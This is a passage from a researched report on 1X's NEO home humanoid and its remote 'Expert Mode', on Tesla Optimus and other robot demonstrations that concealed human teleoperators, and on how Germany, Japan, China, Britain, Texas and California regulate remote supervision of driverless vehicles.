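5. The employee does the chore with the robot's hands. Software can blur the people in view, and the operator cannot send the robot into rooms that the owner has marked as off limits.
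6. The recording becomes a training example for the robot's software.

The operator drives the robot remotely and can therefore serve only one home at a time. 1X describes this more mildly on its product page, where an Expert can "remotely supervise" the robot. If the connection fails, the session ends, but NEO can still act because the model that controls its movements runs on the robot's own computer.

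1X's own pages confirm only part of the press description:

| Feature | In press accounts | In the feature list on 1X's product page |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The owner sets the time | The same |
| Approval | The operator needs the owner's approval | The owner schedules the session; no separate approval step |
| Operator | A US-based employee with a headset | "An Expert from 1X", with no location |
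| Blurring | 1X can blur people | Absent |
| No-go zones | The owner can mark them | Absent |
| Light | The ear rings change colour during a session | The ear rings show the robot's status, with battery and attention as examples |

The missing items are not necessarily doubtful, since Oitzman reports both blurring and no-go zones as promises from 1X. But a promise to a journalist binds the company less than a contract does, and neither promise appears in 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), last updated on 27 October 2025, the day before pre-orders opened. The policy covers the website, orders, payments and cookies, but not the robot's cameras, Expert Mode recordings or visitors to the home. Its section on children concerns only the website.

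Customers still have to consent to this policy when they pre-order. 1X may provide a fuller notice later, since buyers will have to accept separate terms of sale. Until then, customers can't look up how long 1X keeps recordings from their homes or who besides the operator can watch them.

### What outsiders have seen NEO do

In the best-known independent test, around the launch, Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO as it put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and took water from a fridge. An operator with a headset controlled the robot throughout, according to Компьютерра. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, also reports that NEO did nothing autonomously and sometimes fell over.

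A person was choosing the robot's actions when it fell, so the falls point to a problem with its balance or with the remote controls. Recordings of successful sweater folding will not fix either problem. Компьютерра also describes a test by the hosts of Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, in which NEO lost its balance and failed to pick something up from the floor before a person finished the tasks. That account is based on a blog post, so it deserves less weight.

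*Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* (Crowe, 2025) sets a stricter test, which is whether a humanoid can finish a household chore from start to end. Crowe, an editor at The Robot Report, had not seen any do so. Finishing the laundry means emptying pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting the clothes away. A robot that only folds a sweater leaves most of that work to a person.

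These judgements date from late 2025. In July 2026, 1X showed new hands with touch sensors that could screw in a light bulb, assemble Lego and pick grapes. WIRED learned that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements, according to 钟 (2026) in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, from the Chinese site IT168. The demonstration is good evidence that NEO's hands are capable, but it doesn't show whether the software can use them without human help. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, wrote that the hardware still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

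### Børnich's argument

Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder and chief executive, told The Wall Street Journal that buyers accept a "social contract". "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," he said.

The reasoning starts from the shortage of training data for humanoids. A factory robot sees the same parts in the same light every day, so its recordings are of little use for training it on anything else. Homes vary more, because cups get moved to another cupboard or the cat lies on the laundry. 1X worked in industry first, with a wheeled robot called Eve, and agreed in 2022 to supply 140 of them to the security company ADT. *1X*, a profile from the research firm Contrary Research (Segal, 2025), explains that the company then turned to homes because Børnich believes general-purpose intelligence requires this variety. On this view, 1X cannot wait until the robot is ready before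 selling it, because only use in homes can make it ready.

This is plausible given how much data Expert Mode could produce. If 1,000 customers each booked one hour a week, 1X would collect about 52,000 hours of demonstrations a year, roughly the scale of the data Physical Intelligence used to pre-train its model. Each hour would also record a chore that an owner wanted done.

But the argument shows only that robots need data from homes, not that the data has to come from paying customers. A company can rent homes or pay people to let a robot in, so that people who give up their privacy are paid instead of paying. Selling the robots helps 1X pay for its research, which is a reasonable business motive but a weaker reason for a customer to give up privacy.

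1X has given few dates for reducing remote operation. Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Børnich aimed to make NEO more autonomous by 2026. Almost any improvement would meet that goal. 1X's product page gives no end date for Expert Mode.

### The world model

In January 2026, 1X described a way for NEO to learn with fewer demonstrations. NEO's existing control software, Redwood, is a comparatively small model with 160 million parameters that learned from recordings of 1X's robots. 1X also had a "world model", a learned simulator that predicted the result of a given robot movement, which it used mainly to test new versions of the software.

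The new version helps control the robot. According to 1X (2026), when the owner makes a request, a video model generates footage of what NEO would see while carrying it out. An inverse dynamics model then works out which movements would produce that footage, and the robot makes them.

This could reduce the number of demonstrations needed because the two models need different data. The video model can learn what ironing looks like from internet videos. The inverse dynamics model needs recordings from the robot, but only to learn how the robot's movements change what its cameras show, and it can learn this for one chore from recordings of another. 1X still fine-tunes the video model on robot data. In 1X's demos, NEO opened a sliding door, ironed a shirt and brushed a person's hair. The company says the training data included no examples of those tasks.

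1X gave no success rates in the announcement, so it is unclear how often NEO fails at these tasks. Video also doesn't show force, such as how hard someone grips a wine glass, so a robot could copy the movement and still break the glass.

1X says that NEO can now collect its own data instead of relying on human operators. If so, 1X has less reason to let employees watch customers' homes and could in principle end Expert Mode sooner. It would still have reason to record inside those homes, since a robot that learns from its own attempts still films them. A person or a system must also judge whether each attempt succeeded, and at Physical Intelligence people did this. In October 2026, nine months after the announcement, Компьютерра still described operators as a central part of NEO's service.

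### Have customers received one?

It is unclear whether any paying customer had a NEO by early December 2026. On its order page, *NEO*, 1X promises to start US deliveries in 2026. On 3 November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called the robot "upcoming" and recalled Børnich's promise to put it in homes by the end of the year. Some 1X employees had by then taken home a spare NEO head, which found and played a film on request.

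1X had expected to move faster. Segal reported a plan to make thousands of robots in 2025 and tens of thousands in 2026, and wrote in September 2025 that consumer deployments had begun. 1X started taking orders a month later, so these deployments were probably with test users. Notebookcheck's *1X NEO* (2026) reported in May that the first NEOs were doing simple logistics work in 1X's factory in Hayward, California. The company aimed to produce more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027.

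1X has not published the share of NEO's work that operators do. The company could easily calculate it because it schedules every session. Without that figure, buyers can't tell whether the robot works mostly on its own or mostly under remote control.

### What an operator costs

NEO's subscription price of $499 a month gives 1X a strong reason to make Expert Mode temporary. If an operator costs $20 an hour, the same assumption as for delivery robots, the subscription would pay for about 25 hours of remote work a month, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. 1X estimates that NEO could save people 2.3 hours of chores a day, according to Segal. Operators doing all of that work would cost about $1,400 a month.

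Even if 1X spent the whole subscription on wages, NEO would therefore have to do about 64% of those chores without an operator. The actual share would have to be higher, because the robot costs money to build and repair and a person working through a robot is probably slower than one in the room. If a customer buys the robot instead, the $20,000 price would cover 1,000 hours of operators' time, or about 14 months at 2.3 hours a day.

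Remote operation becomes harder to sustain as sales grow. If 1X sold 100,000 robots and each owner booked one hour a week, the sessions would require 2,500 full-time operators. The company can limit the hours, because its pre-order terms don't promise customers a particular number. That would protect 1X's finances, but owners would have to do the chores NEO can't do on its own.

Crowe thinks 1X should instead sell the remote worker as the product. A "remote maid" could earn subscription income in homes, hotels and care facilities long before autonomy matures, while producing the training data for it. This would also describe more honestly what NEO can do now. At $499 a month, though, the service would be viable only if customers needed just a few hours a week or operators earned much less than $20 an hour.

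### Figure's different approach

Figure's robots have done more of their learning outside customers' homes than 1X's have, because Figure pays for videos of chores and tests its robots in rented homes. 钟 judged 1X clearly behind Figure, whose robot had washed dishes autonomously early in 2026, and described remote help as 1X's way of getting into homes sooner.

Under Figure's approach, no remote operator sees into customers' homes, but customers would have to finish the many chores at which its robots still fail. 1X's customers get more chores done but have to let a stranger operate the robot in their home. Another rival, the Chinese company Unitree, tells buyers that most tasks will need remote operation so the robots can learn, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

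### Strangers, guests and children

Defenders of NEO point out that people already let housekeepers, plumbers and electricians into their homes, and that 1X's staff connect only when the owner asks. The comparison holds for the visit itself, since a housekeeper may also see a hospital letter on the table and remember it. But an Expert Mode session leaves a recording, which 1X wants to keep and use. Blurring people doesn't hide the letter, and it works only when the software detects a person. A no-go zone keeps the robot out of the bedroom, but its cameras might still see in through an open door.

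Kyle Vogt, the former head of Cruise who now runs a home robot start-up, The Bot Company, expects people to accept remote operators in their homes. Crowe reports that Vogt compares them to Airbnb and Uber, which also raised privacy fears before becoming ordinary. Both sides agree to those arrangements, but when a NEO owner approves a session, nobody asks the dinner guests, babysitter or neighbour's child who may be there.

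1X responds to this with the light and the blurring. The light helps only if guests know what its colour means, and toddlers won't. Owners could solve much of the problem by booking sessions when the house is empty, which suits most chores. This works much less well for elderly people who need help at home, although they may gain the most from the robot.

Privacy law may also restrict NEO. Sony could not sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois because of the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. Aibo used facial recognition to tell family members apart. Whether NEO falls under the same law depends on whether its software identifies people by their faces or voices. Blurring alone would not require that.

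### The operators

1X has said less about its operators than about its customers' privacy. According to press accounts, they are employees in the United States, which probably gives them more protection than the contractors abroad who steer some delivery robots. Their pay, hours in the headset and the number of homes each one serves are not public. They may see things in a home that they would rather not, and 1X has not explained publicly what they should do if they witness an accident or violence, whereas Waymo has a separate team for emergencies.

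The operators are also training the software meant to replace them. Many other human backup workers do the same, but few of their employers say as plainly as 1X that the job is temporary. Crowe also thinks 1X should protect operators' anonymity, because a customer who dislikes how someone folded the laundry might try to find out who it was.

### Hacking

An intruder who took over NEO would control a moving camera and a pair of hands inside the house. BGR notes that sceptics worry about this even if 1X vets every operator. The risk extends beyond booked sessions, because 1X also advertises that owners can pilot their NEO "from anywhere in the world" with the app and a headset. A stolen account might therefore be enough to take over the robot, depending on how 1X secures that feature.

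1X's design limits the physical harm NEO could do. The robot is light, its joints can't pinch fingers, and its soft body and cable-driven arms are meant to move gently. But it can carry 55 pounds, walk, and open the front door. 1X concedes in its privacy policy that "no system is 100% secure". That statement is about data collected through its website and sales, but it applies at least as much to a robot.

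### If autonomy comes late

People who have only pre-ordered risk little. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the $200 deposit buys a place on a waiting list, with no promised date. Customers can get it back until 14 days after 1X invites them to complete the order. The terms also state that the published specifications are not a warranty, and they cap the company's liability at the deposit.

Customers who pay the full $20,000 for a NEO take a larger risk, because its usefulness depends on future software and on a remote service that 1X could reduce. If both disappointed, the robot would only open doors, fetch objects and turn off lights, unless the owner put on a headset and did other chores through it. Touretzky (2025), in *first humanoid home robot*, a message to a mailing list on AI education, calls the operators an interim strategy and endorses the video reviewer Marques Brownlee's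 criticism that 1X is following a "fake it 'til you make it" approach, which often leads to disappointment.

1X responds that the robot will improve with every software update and that early customers know what they are agreeing to. The second claim is fair, since 1X has talked openly about its operators from the start. Subscribing is a safer way to test the first claim than buying. Merritt reports a six-month minimum, so a customer would spend about $3,000 to find out how much NEO does alone. Monthly payments would take 40 months to reach the purchase price.

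## Humanoid demonstrations that hid their remote operators

1X told buyers from the start that its staff would sometimes steer NEO. Tesla has been less open about the operators of its humanoid, Optimus. Observers have detected or suspected a hidden operator in three Tesla demonstrations, and the evidence is firm for two.

### Three Optimus demonstrations

On 15 January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video with the words "Optimus folds a shirt". New Atlas' *Busted* pointed to an operator's glove that poked into the frame. About 30 minutes after the post, according to Samaa TV, Musk added that Optimus "cannot yet do this autonomously" but certainly would one day, without needing a fixed table and a box holding a single shirt. A person had therefore steered the robot, in a scene Tesla had arranged to suit it. New Atlas reports that Musk added the note after observers objected. IoT World Today's *Tesla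 Humanoid Robot Optimus Folds Laundry in New Video* treated the clip as a showcase of dexterity, which is fair, since folding a shirt takes dexterity even under remote control.

At Tesla's "We, Robot" party on 10 October 2024, on a film studio lot near Los Angeles, people outside the company could interact with Optimus for the first time. The robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors. On the webcast, Musk said Optimus could babysit, walk the dog and fetch groceries, and did not mention remote help. A guest asked the robot behind the bar whether someone was controlling it and posted its reply, quoted in Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’*: "Today, I am assisted by a human." Electrek noticed a Tesla employee with a signalling device near each robot.

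Four days later, Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024) cited anonymous people familiar with the matter who said that employees elsewhere had overseen many of the interactions, while the robots walked under their own software. Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, too late to get the software ready. The robot bartender's reply to the guest supports the sources' account. The investor Gene Munster, who attended, said he had been "fooled". Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg. Popular Science later wrote that Tesla had admitted to remote operation at past events. For this event, the closest thing to an admission is the bartender's reply, which the guest heard but webcast viewers did not.

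The evidence of remote operation is weaker for an Optimus robot that fell at "Autonomy Visualized", a Tesla store event in Miami in December 2025. The robot was handing out bottles of water and knocked some of them over. It then raised both hands to its face as if pulling something off its head, and fell backwards. Electrek's report, which Newsio reposted as *Tesla Optimus robot takes a suspicious tumble in new demo* (2025), concluded that the robot had copied an operator removing a virtual-reality headset. In *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote that nobody outside Tesla knew what had happened. Tesla did not respond to Popular Science and did not immediately respond to Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez's magazine.

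Two months earlier Musk had called a video of Optimus practising martial arts "AI, not tele-operated", and had told investors that nobody was controlling the robot when it performed kung fu at a film premiere. Those statements concerned other occasions, so the Miami video doesn't disprove them.

The gesture in Miami most likely came from a remote operator, but the robot could also have learned it in training. Tesla has trained Optimus on recordings of workers wearing headsets and motion-capture suits, and software that learns by imitation can pick up incidental movements. If engineers left the ends of some recordings in the training data, Optimus could have learned the motion of taking off a headset. It would be a strange coincidence, though, for that motion to appear just after the robot had knocked over the bottles.

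### Other makers

*Behind the Curtain*, an essay published by Just Tech, describes a similar deception. Its writer spent a year inside a robotics lab and attended industry conferences. At one conference, a speaker asked a humanoid to "give me a hug", and it did. An operator hidden from the audience directed every movement, using a headset and a remote control. The account is first-hand, but others can't check it because the essay doesn't name the robot's maker.

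The same writer watched a humanoid finish an obstacle race with four engineers around it. Two held a frame to catch the robot if it fell, and two steered it by keyboard and remote control. The camera operator kept only the robot in the shot.

In 2026 Qualia, a software company that makes training infrastructure and no hardware, posted a video of a nonexistent humanoid washing dishes. According to Oracore's *DeepMind’s robot partner demo exposed a fake humanoid*, Qualia's founder, Fabian Kerj, later admitted that "the humanoid is not a real robot".

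Viewers have also suspected remote operators when there probably were none. In May 2026 Figure livestreamed three of its humanoids taking turns to sort packages. One seemed to touch its head, and some viewers took this as a sign that a remote operator was wearing a headset, according to TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight*. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, said in Bloomberg's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026) that there was "absolutely no teleoperation". He said the robot moves its left hand up and out of the way every time it turns left for packages.

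TechRadar's reporter did not believe the suspicion either, arguing that Figure had no reason to lie, but a company trying to sell robots does have a reason. Adcock's explanation is more persuasive because anyone with the recording could check it, and a single left turn without the movement would refute it. His numbers are also consistent, since the robots had handled close to 60,000 packages in about 50 hours, or one every three seconds, which is the speed he gave. However, the stream doesn't prove that nobody helped or that the robots sorted well. Adcock's goal was a 90% success rate when turning packages over to scan their barcodes, so the rate was presumably lower at the time.

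### How observers try to spot an operator

Observers look for a handful of clues, and each has an innocent explanation or a way around it:

| Clue | Why it suggests an operator | Why it is not conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| A delay before the robot reacts | People need about a quarter of a second to react, and the data link adds more | Large models also need time to compute, and an operator backstage has almost no link delay |
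| Odd movements of the head or hands | They may make sense only for someone wearing a headset | Software can copy such habits from recordings of operators |
| Cuts in the video | Editors can remove takeovers and failed attempts | An operator can steer through hours of uncut video |
| Someone with a controller nearby | The person may be steering | The device may be only an emergency stop, and the real operator may be in another room |
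| A good response to an unexpected request | People handle surprises better than most robot software does | Software is improving, and makers can rehearse requests that look spontaneous |

Very quick reactions are better evidence than slow ones about whether a person is controlling a robot. If a robot repeatedly responds to surprises faster than any person could, software must be producing those responses, though a person could still be choosing the task.

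The dim light at Tesla's party is weaker evidence of human help than it looks. Heise's *We, Robots* argued that robots could not have performed so well in it without people, but an operator who sees through the robot's cameras has to work with the same dark picture. Heise also cited a slip of the tongue by one of the robots, which is better evidence of a human voice but doesn't show who was moving the arms.

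An outside examiner could detect a remote operator much more reliably than any viewer by switching off the robot's wireless connection. Adcock says Figure's software runs entirely on board, so its robots should keep sorting packages without a connection. A robot that kept working could not be under remote control, but one that stopped might be relying on models in a data centre rather than a remote operator.

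### What makers disclose

After the shirt video, other robot makers began adding the words "no teleoperation" to their clips, according to Gizmodo's *Robot Makers Try to Reassure Public They’re Legit*. The practice has not become standard. On 28 October 2026 Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from six makers for a statement about autonomy, either in the video or on the maker's own page:

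| Maker | Videos | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 3 | Autonomous |
| AGIBOT | 1 | Partly labelled |
| Boston Dynamics | 3 | None |
| Unitree | 1 | None |
| UBTECH | 1 | None |
| 1X | 1 | Not checked, because the video had no captions to read |

Six of the ten videos came from two companies, so the count is a poor guide to the whole industry. It also records only what makers claim, and neither a label nor its absence is proof of whether someone was steering.

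Unitree labelled a September post "Fully Autonomous" but left its October launch video for the H2-X humanoid unlabelled. In the launch video, which had 14.7 million impressions on X, the robot fights off an intruder and lifts a car off a trapped person. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a robotics newsletter, noted that the video never shows whether an operator was steering.

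The reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed out that 1X's NEO launch video labelled two scenes as autonomous, answering the door and putting away dishes. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, replied that everything the video presented as AI was "100% autonomous". Labelling individual scenes is more useful than labelling a whole video, because viewers can see which chores the maker does not claim the robot did autonomously.

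### Why a label is not enough

Token Runner proposes that every robot video should state who is holding the controller. That would have exposed the remote operator in the shirt video, but it would not reveal how many attempts the maker needed. In the lab that the Just Tech essay describes, a robot failed for months to take the cap off a bottle, and its one success became one second of the demonstration video. If a robot working autonomously completes a chore once in 20 attempts on average, engineers who film 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of getting at least one successful take, which they can truthfully label autonomous.

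Even an honest clip of a single attempt is weak evidence because it is short. By the calculation used earlier for robotaxi deaths, a robot that gets through a two-minute clip without a takeover could still need help as often as every 40 seconds on average. If Figure's robots really sorted packages for 50 hours without help, they could still need it as often as about every 17 hours. The livestream is therefore far better evidence than a polished clip, although it covers only one task on one conveyor belt.

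Figure set a stricter standard in its September tests in rented homes, where it counted safety interventions as failures and used one fixed software version for each chore. A company that repeated such a test every few months could show whether its robots needed less help. But Figure chose the chores and counted the failures itself. Humanoid.guide's *Robotics Summit Report Flags Humanoid Teleoperation Limits* calls for evidence that is harder to stage, such as peer-reviewed tests, real deployments without constant remote operation, and repeated handling of objects while something unexpected disturbs the robot. Companies would need months or years to produce this evidence, though they could meet Token Runner's standard immediately.

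Regulators require more disclosure from robotaxi companies than from humanoid makers, and NHTSA's crash reports revealed Tesla's remote-driving crashes. NHTSA's reporting rules cover vehicles on public roads, so they do not apply to a humanoid that drops a tray or falls over in a shop. Robotaxi companies also refuse to publish how often people intervene, but outsiders can count their crashes and estimate their miles.

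Most of Optimus's work also happens where outsiders can't watch it. The Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that by November 2026 Tesla was building several hundred third-generation robots a week and keeping them in its own facilities to collect training data. It also reported that Musk had promised an "authentic" demonstration of Optimus within two months, instead of an edited highlight reel. The newspaper interpreted this to mean that no one would be controlling the robot remotely, but an unedited video could still show a remotely operated robot.

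On 5 and 6 December, Tesla showed Optimus to the British public for the first time, at an ice-rink event in London. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (2026) reports that the robot waved to visitors and picked up objects from a table, but not whether software or a person controlled it. Two years earlier, at the Los Angeles party, Optimus had poured drinks with human help. Tesla hasn't published an intervention rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of its operators, if any, it removed between the two events.

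## Laws that require a human supervisor and laws that do not

A maker of home humanoids decides how many people supervise its robots. Driverless vehicles use public roads, and lawmakers have begun to make that decision for the companies that run them. Germany, Japan and China require a person in a defined supervisory role. Britain and Texas hold the company responsible and let it choose its staff. California debated a fixed staffing ratio in 2026 and then passed a law without one.

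| Place | Human role | Ratio or response time | Who answers for harm or offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A natural person as "technical supervision" | No ratio; must act without delay | The vehicle's keeper |
| Japan | A designated supervisor, aboard or remote | No fixed ratio | The company running the service |
| China | A safety officer, aboard or, for some taxis, remote | At least one officer for every three taxis | The operator, which must be insured |
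| Britain | A licensed operator must detect and handle problems | Left to regulations | The insurer pays first and can recover from the manufacturer |
| California | A remote person who can help first responders | 30 seconds to answer | The manufacturer, which must be able to pay $5 million |
| Texas | None | None | The owner of the driving system, for traffic offences |

### Germany and Japan: a designated person

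Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles since July 2021, in operating areas that the authorities approve. EU rules for approving vehicles assumed a person at the controls, as the government explained in its bill to the German parliament, so Germany wrote its own. A natural person must still exercise technical supervision over the vehicle and be able to intervene in an emergency, according to *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*, a guide by the law firm Luther.

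German law has in effect made remote assistance a legally defined role. If a van blocks the lane and the only way round it crosses a solid white line, the vehicle may not break the rule on its own authority. It proposes the manoeuvre to a human supervisor and sends data about the scene, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. The vehicle must then check the manoeuvre itself and stop safely if it would endanger anyone. The supervisor does not steer the vehicle remotely, but must be able to switch it off and must contact the passengers without delay once it has stopped in a minimal risk condition.

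German law is also stricter than California's about where a vehicle may stop. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung*, a 2021 committee text, defines the minimal risk condition as a standstill at the safest possible place. California copies SAE's definition, which does not specify where to stop. A robotaxi that halts on an elevated ring road, as one did in Wuhan, meets the German definition only if it could not have reached anywhere safer.

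Liability rests mainly with the keeper, the person or company that runs the vehicle. Kleemann and Arzt (2021) observed in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that a private person who wanted a self-driving car for personal use could hardly meet the keeper's duties. A household would probably have to pay a service to supervise the car.

The Act has no mechanism for dropping the supervisor as evidence accumulates, so parliament would have to amend it. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, proposes the smaller change of letting a legal person, such as a company, hold the role as well. People would still do the supervising, but the law would no longer tie the duty to an identifiable human.

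In a 2019 guideline, Japan's transport ministry told bus and taxi companies that the remote operator of a driverless service took on a driver's legal duties, and that the service had to be as safe and convenient as one with a driver aboard. Since April 2023, the Road Traffic Act has had separate rules for Level 4 services. The company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor, who rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely and does not have to drive. If the monitoring equipment fails, the supervisor must end the automated operation immediately.

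Unlike a staffing ratio, the Japanese rule deals directly with a lost connection, but it still depends on the vehicle being able to stop somewhere sensible by itself.

### China: one officer for three taxis

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require buses, and in principle trucks, to carry a driver or safety officer. Taxis may use remote safety officers in designated areas if the city government approves, with at least one officer for every three vehicles.

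Read literally, the exception covers almost nothing. It applies only to "fully autonomous" taxis, which correspond to SAE Level 5 in the national standard that the guidelines use for their categories. "Highly autonomous" taxis, the equivalent of Level 4, must have an officer on board. Today's robotaxis are Level 4, yet Wuhan and other cities have let them operate without one. City permits and pilot schemes have evidently mattered more than the ministry's wording.

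The officer also has a harder job than a Waymo assistant, because the Chinese Ministry of Transport expects officers to be able to take control of the vehicle in a critical situation. One person can't do that for three moving cars at once, so the ratio works only if no two of them need help at the same moment.

Other, less-noticed parts of the guidelines may be more useful. Vehicles must record their status, including any remote control commands they received, for at least the 90 seconds before an accident or a driving software failure. In the United States, investigators had to use interviews to reconstruct what Cruise's assistants saw, and Tesla left the remote operator out of some of its crash reports. A compulsory log would supply much of this missing information.

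The ministry issued the guidelines as a trial. They let local authorities set stricter requirements but have no provision for looser ones. Human Progress nevertheless reported that regulators had loosened the one-to-three rule. After the Wuhan stoppage, China suspended new Level 4 licences. Officials can change such rules easily, in response to either evidence or the latest news.

China is making safety officer a recognised occupation. In January 2025 the transport ministry's research academy was drafting an operating standard for remote officers in robotaxi trials, and in September 2025 China's Road Traffic Safety Association published a revised standard for the skills, training and assessment of safety staff.

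### Britain and Texas: the company decides

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a licensed operator to oversee any journey a vehicle makes with nobody responsible for it on board. The operator must detect problems and respond to them, but the Act doesn't prescribe how many people that takes. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also makes it an offence to withhold or falsify safety information, which would have mattered in the Cruise case. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so it has no operating record yet.

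A 2025 Texas law does not require companies to employ remote staff for driverless vehicles, but they need state authorisation to run the vehicles commercially. A company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition. It must also carry insurance and give first responders a plan for dealing with the vehicles, which is hard to write without somebody for the police to call. The state can suspend an authorisation if the vehicles prove dangerous.

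The two systems don't need to be amended as software improves, because they never specified how large a role humans must play. Their weakness is that outsiders can't tell from the rules how many people a company has on duty, and Texas doesn't require the company to publish the number.

### California: thirty seconds, but no ratio

California's staged permits require 50,000 test miles per phase from light vehicles and 500,000 from heavy trucks. Light vehicles need another 25,000 miles to extend a driverless area. These distances are too short to prove much on their own. By the rule used earlier for robotaxi deaths, even 50,000 miles without a crash would only rule out crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles. Approval therefore depends mostly on the safety case, which the state may ask outside experts to review.

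For remote staff, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules adopted in April 2026, separates two jobs:

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Performs some or all of the driving in real time | Gives information, advice or a new goal |
| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Driving licence | Held for three years, with a nearly clean record | Any valid licence |
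| Training | Certified for each task | Certified for each type of request |
| Number on duty | Company describes its system for assigning staff | Company explains how it works out the number |

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends the same rules to commercial services. Companies must also disclose the average and maximum delay between vehicle and assistant, and show that they accounted for this delay in testing.

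The California DMV first proposed permits for assistants too. It dropped them, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, because assistants do not perform the driving task and because they change jobs so often that individual permits would burden the industry. The second reason is odd, since high turnover is a reason to check people more carefully. The first is the industry's distinction between advice and control. Under that distinction, the assistant in Novi who told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals would not have needed a permit.

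A separate law, in force since 1 July 2026, requires companies to have a person on call whenever one of their driverless vehicles is on a public road, however good the software becomes. That person must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, know the vehicles' situation, and be able to stop a vehicle, move it as directed or let an official move it. Officials standing beside a vehicle must be able to reach someone just as fast through its speaker. They can also order vehicles out of an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the order on to its fleet. San Francisco's dispatchers had none of these guarantees during the power cut.

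The dispute over a ratio of remote workers to vehicles came with Senate Bill 1246. The California Senate Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) analysed a version in April that would have required one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles at all times. All remote staff would have had to live in the United States and hold a California licence. Technicians would have had to reach an incident within ten minutes, and every vehicle would have needed an emergency steering wheel.

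Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, argued that first responders could not wait on "understaffed remote operators" who were each responsible for dozens of cars. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, called such mandates arbitrary in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. It also objected that the bill treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike even though their tasks are vastly different.

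The committee's own analysis weakened the case for the number. Studies had recommended anything from one worker per two vehicles to one per twelve, and a recent experiment found that five to seven vehicles per worker was best and that nine might be too many in a surge. Participants in that experiment monitored simulated vehicles. Waymo's assistants only answer questions and do not monitor vehicles, so the studies can't show whether its ratio of about one to 43 is reckless or safe.

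With 3,000 cars on the road, the ratio would have required Waymo to have 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. At the $20 an hour assumed earlier for delivery robots and the 400,000 weekly rides Waymo reported in February, remote labour would have cost $8.40 per ride instead of about 60 cents.

The governor signed a different bill on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) contains these duties:

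- Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.
- Remote staff must be able to respond immediately to every call for their help, and the company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions that its own planning predicts.
- The company must send a technician at once after a crash or when an emergency official asks, and the state will set guidelines for arrival times.
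- If a fault strikes the whole fleet, the company must tell local authorities where its vehicles are.
- Cities and counties can sue for civil penalties.

The law's summary has no ratio, although GovBuddy's own description at the top of the page still lists one. The rule on remote drivers may change nothing at first. Waymo is the only company in Senator Markey's inquiry with staff abroad, and it says it has no remote drivers. Its assistants in the Philippines therefore appear to be unaffected, even though the law's opening findings say that anyone giving remote input to a vehicle must be in the country.

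California requires remote staff for commercial vehicles built without manual controls, because a police officer has no controls to use in an emergency. The staff must be able to put the vehicle in neutral, move it as an official directs or switch it off. Tesla's Cybercab is such a vehicle, and its compliance with federal equipment standards is under audit.

California's law still has two gaps. First, companies do not have to respond immediately when a wider telecommunications failure cuts the vehicle off, and the San Francisco power cut that inspired much of the bill also knocked out cellular networks. Second, an earlier draft would have made companies report every month how often remote staff exercised control, which is close to the figure that Markey could not get, but the summary of the final law lists response times, obstructions, crashes and immobilisations instead. California counts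 a vehicle as immobilised only if someone has to fetch it or drive it, so a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and drives on once an assistant answers does not count as immobilised.

### No federal rule for remote staff

The United States has no federal standard for who may assist a driverless vehicle, from where or how quickly. On 31 March 2026 Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate, citing the companies' refusal to say how often staff intervene, but wrote that remote assistants were not inherently unsafe and might be an important safeguard. The same day, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey promised a bill covering where assistants work, the delay on the link, their qualifications and reporting by the companies, but did not list a staffing ratio.

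In July NHTSA wrote to robotaxi companies about their interference with first responders, but the letter does not set a standard for remote staff. For now, a company can run the same car under California's 30-second rule and Texas's authorisation. Its obligations to the people who deal with the car when it stops differ between the two states.

### Ratio or response time

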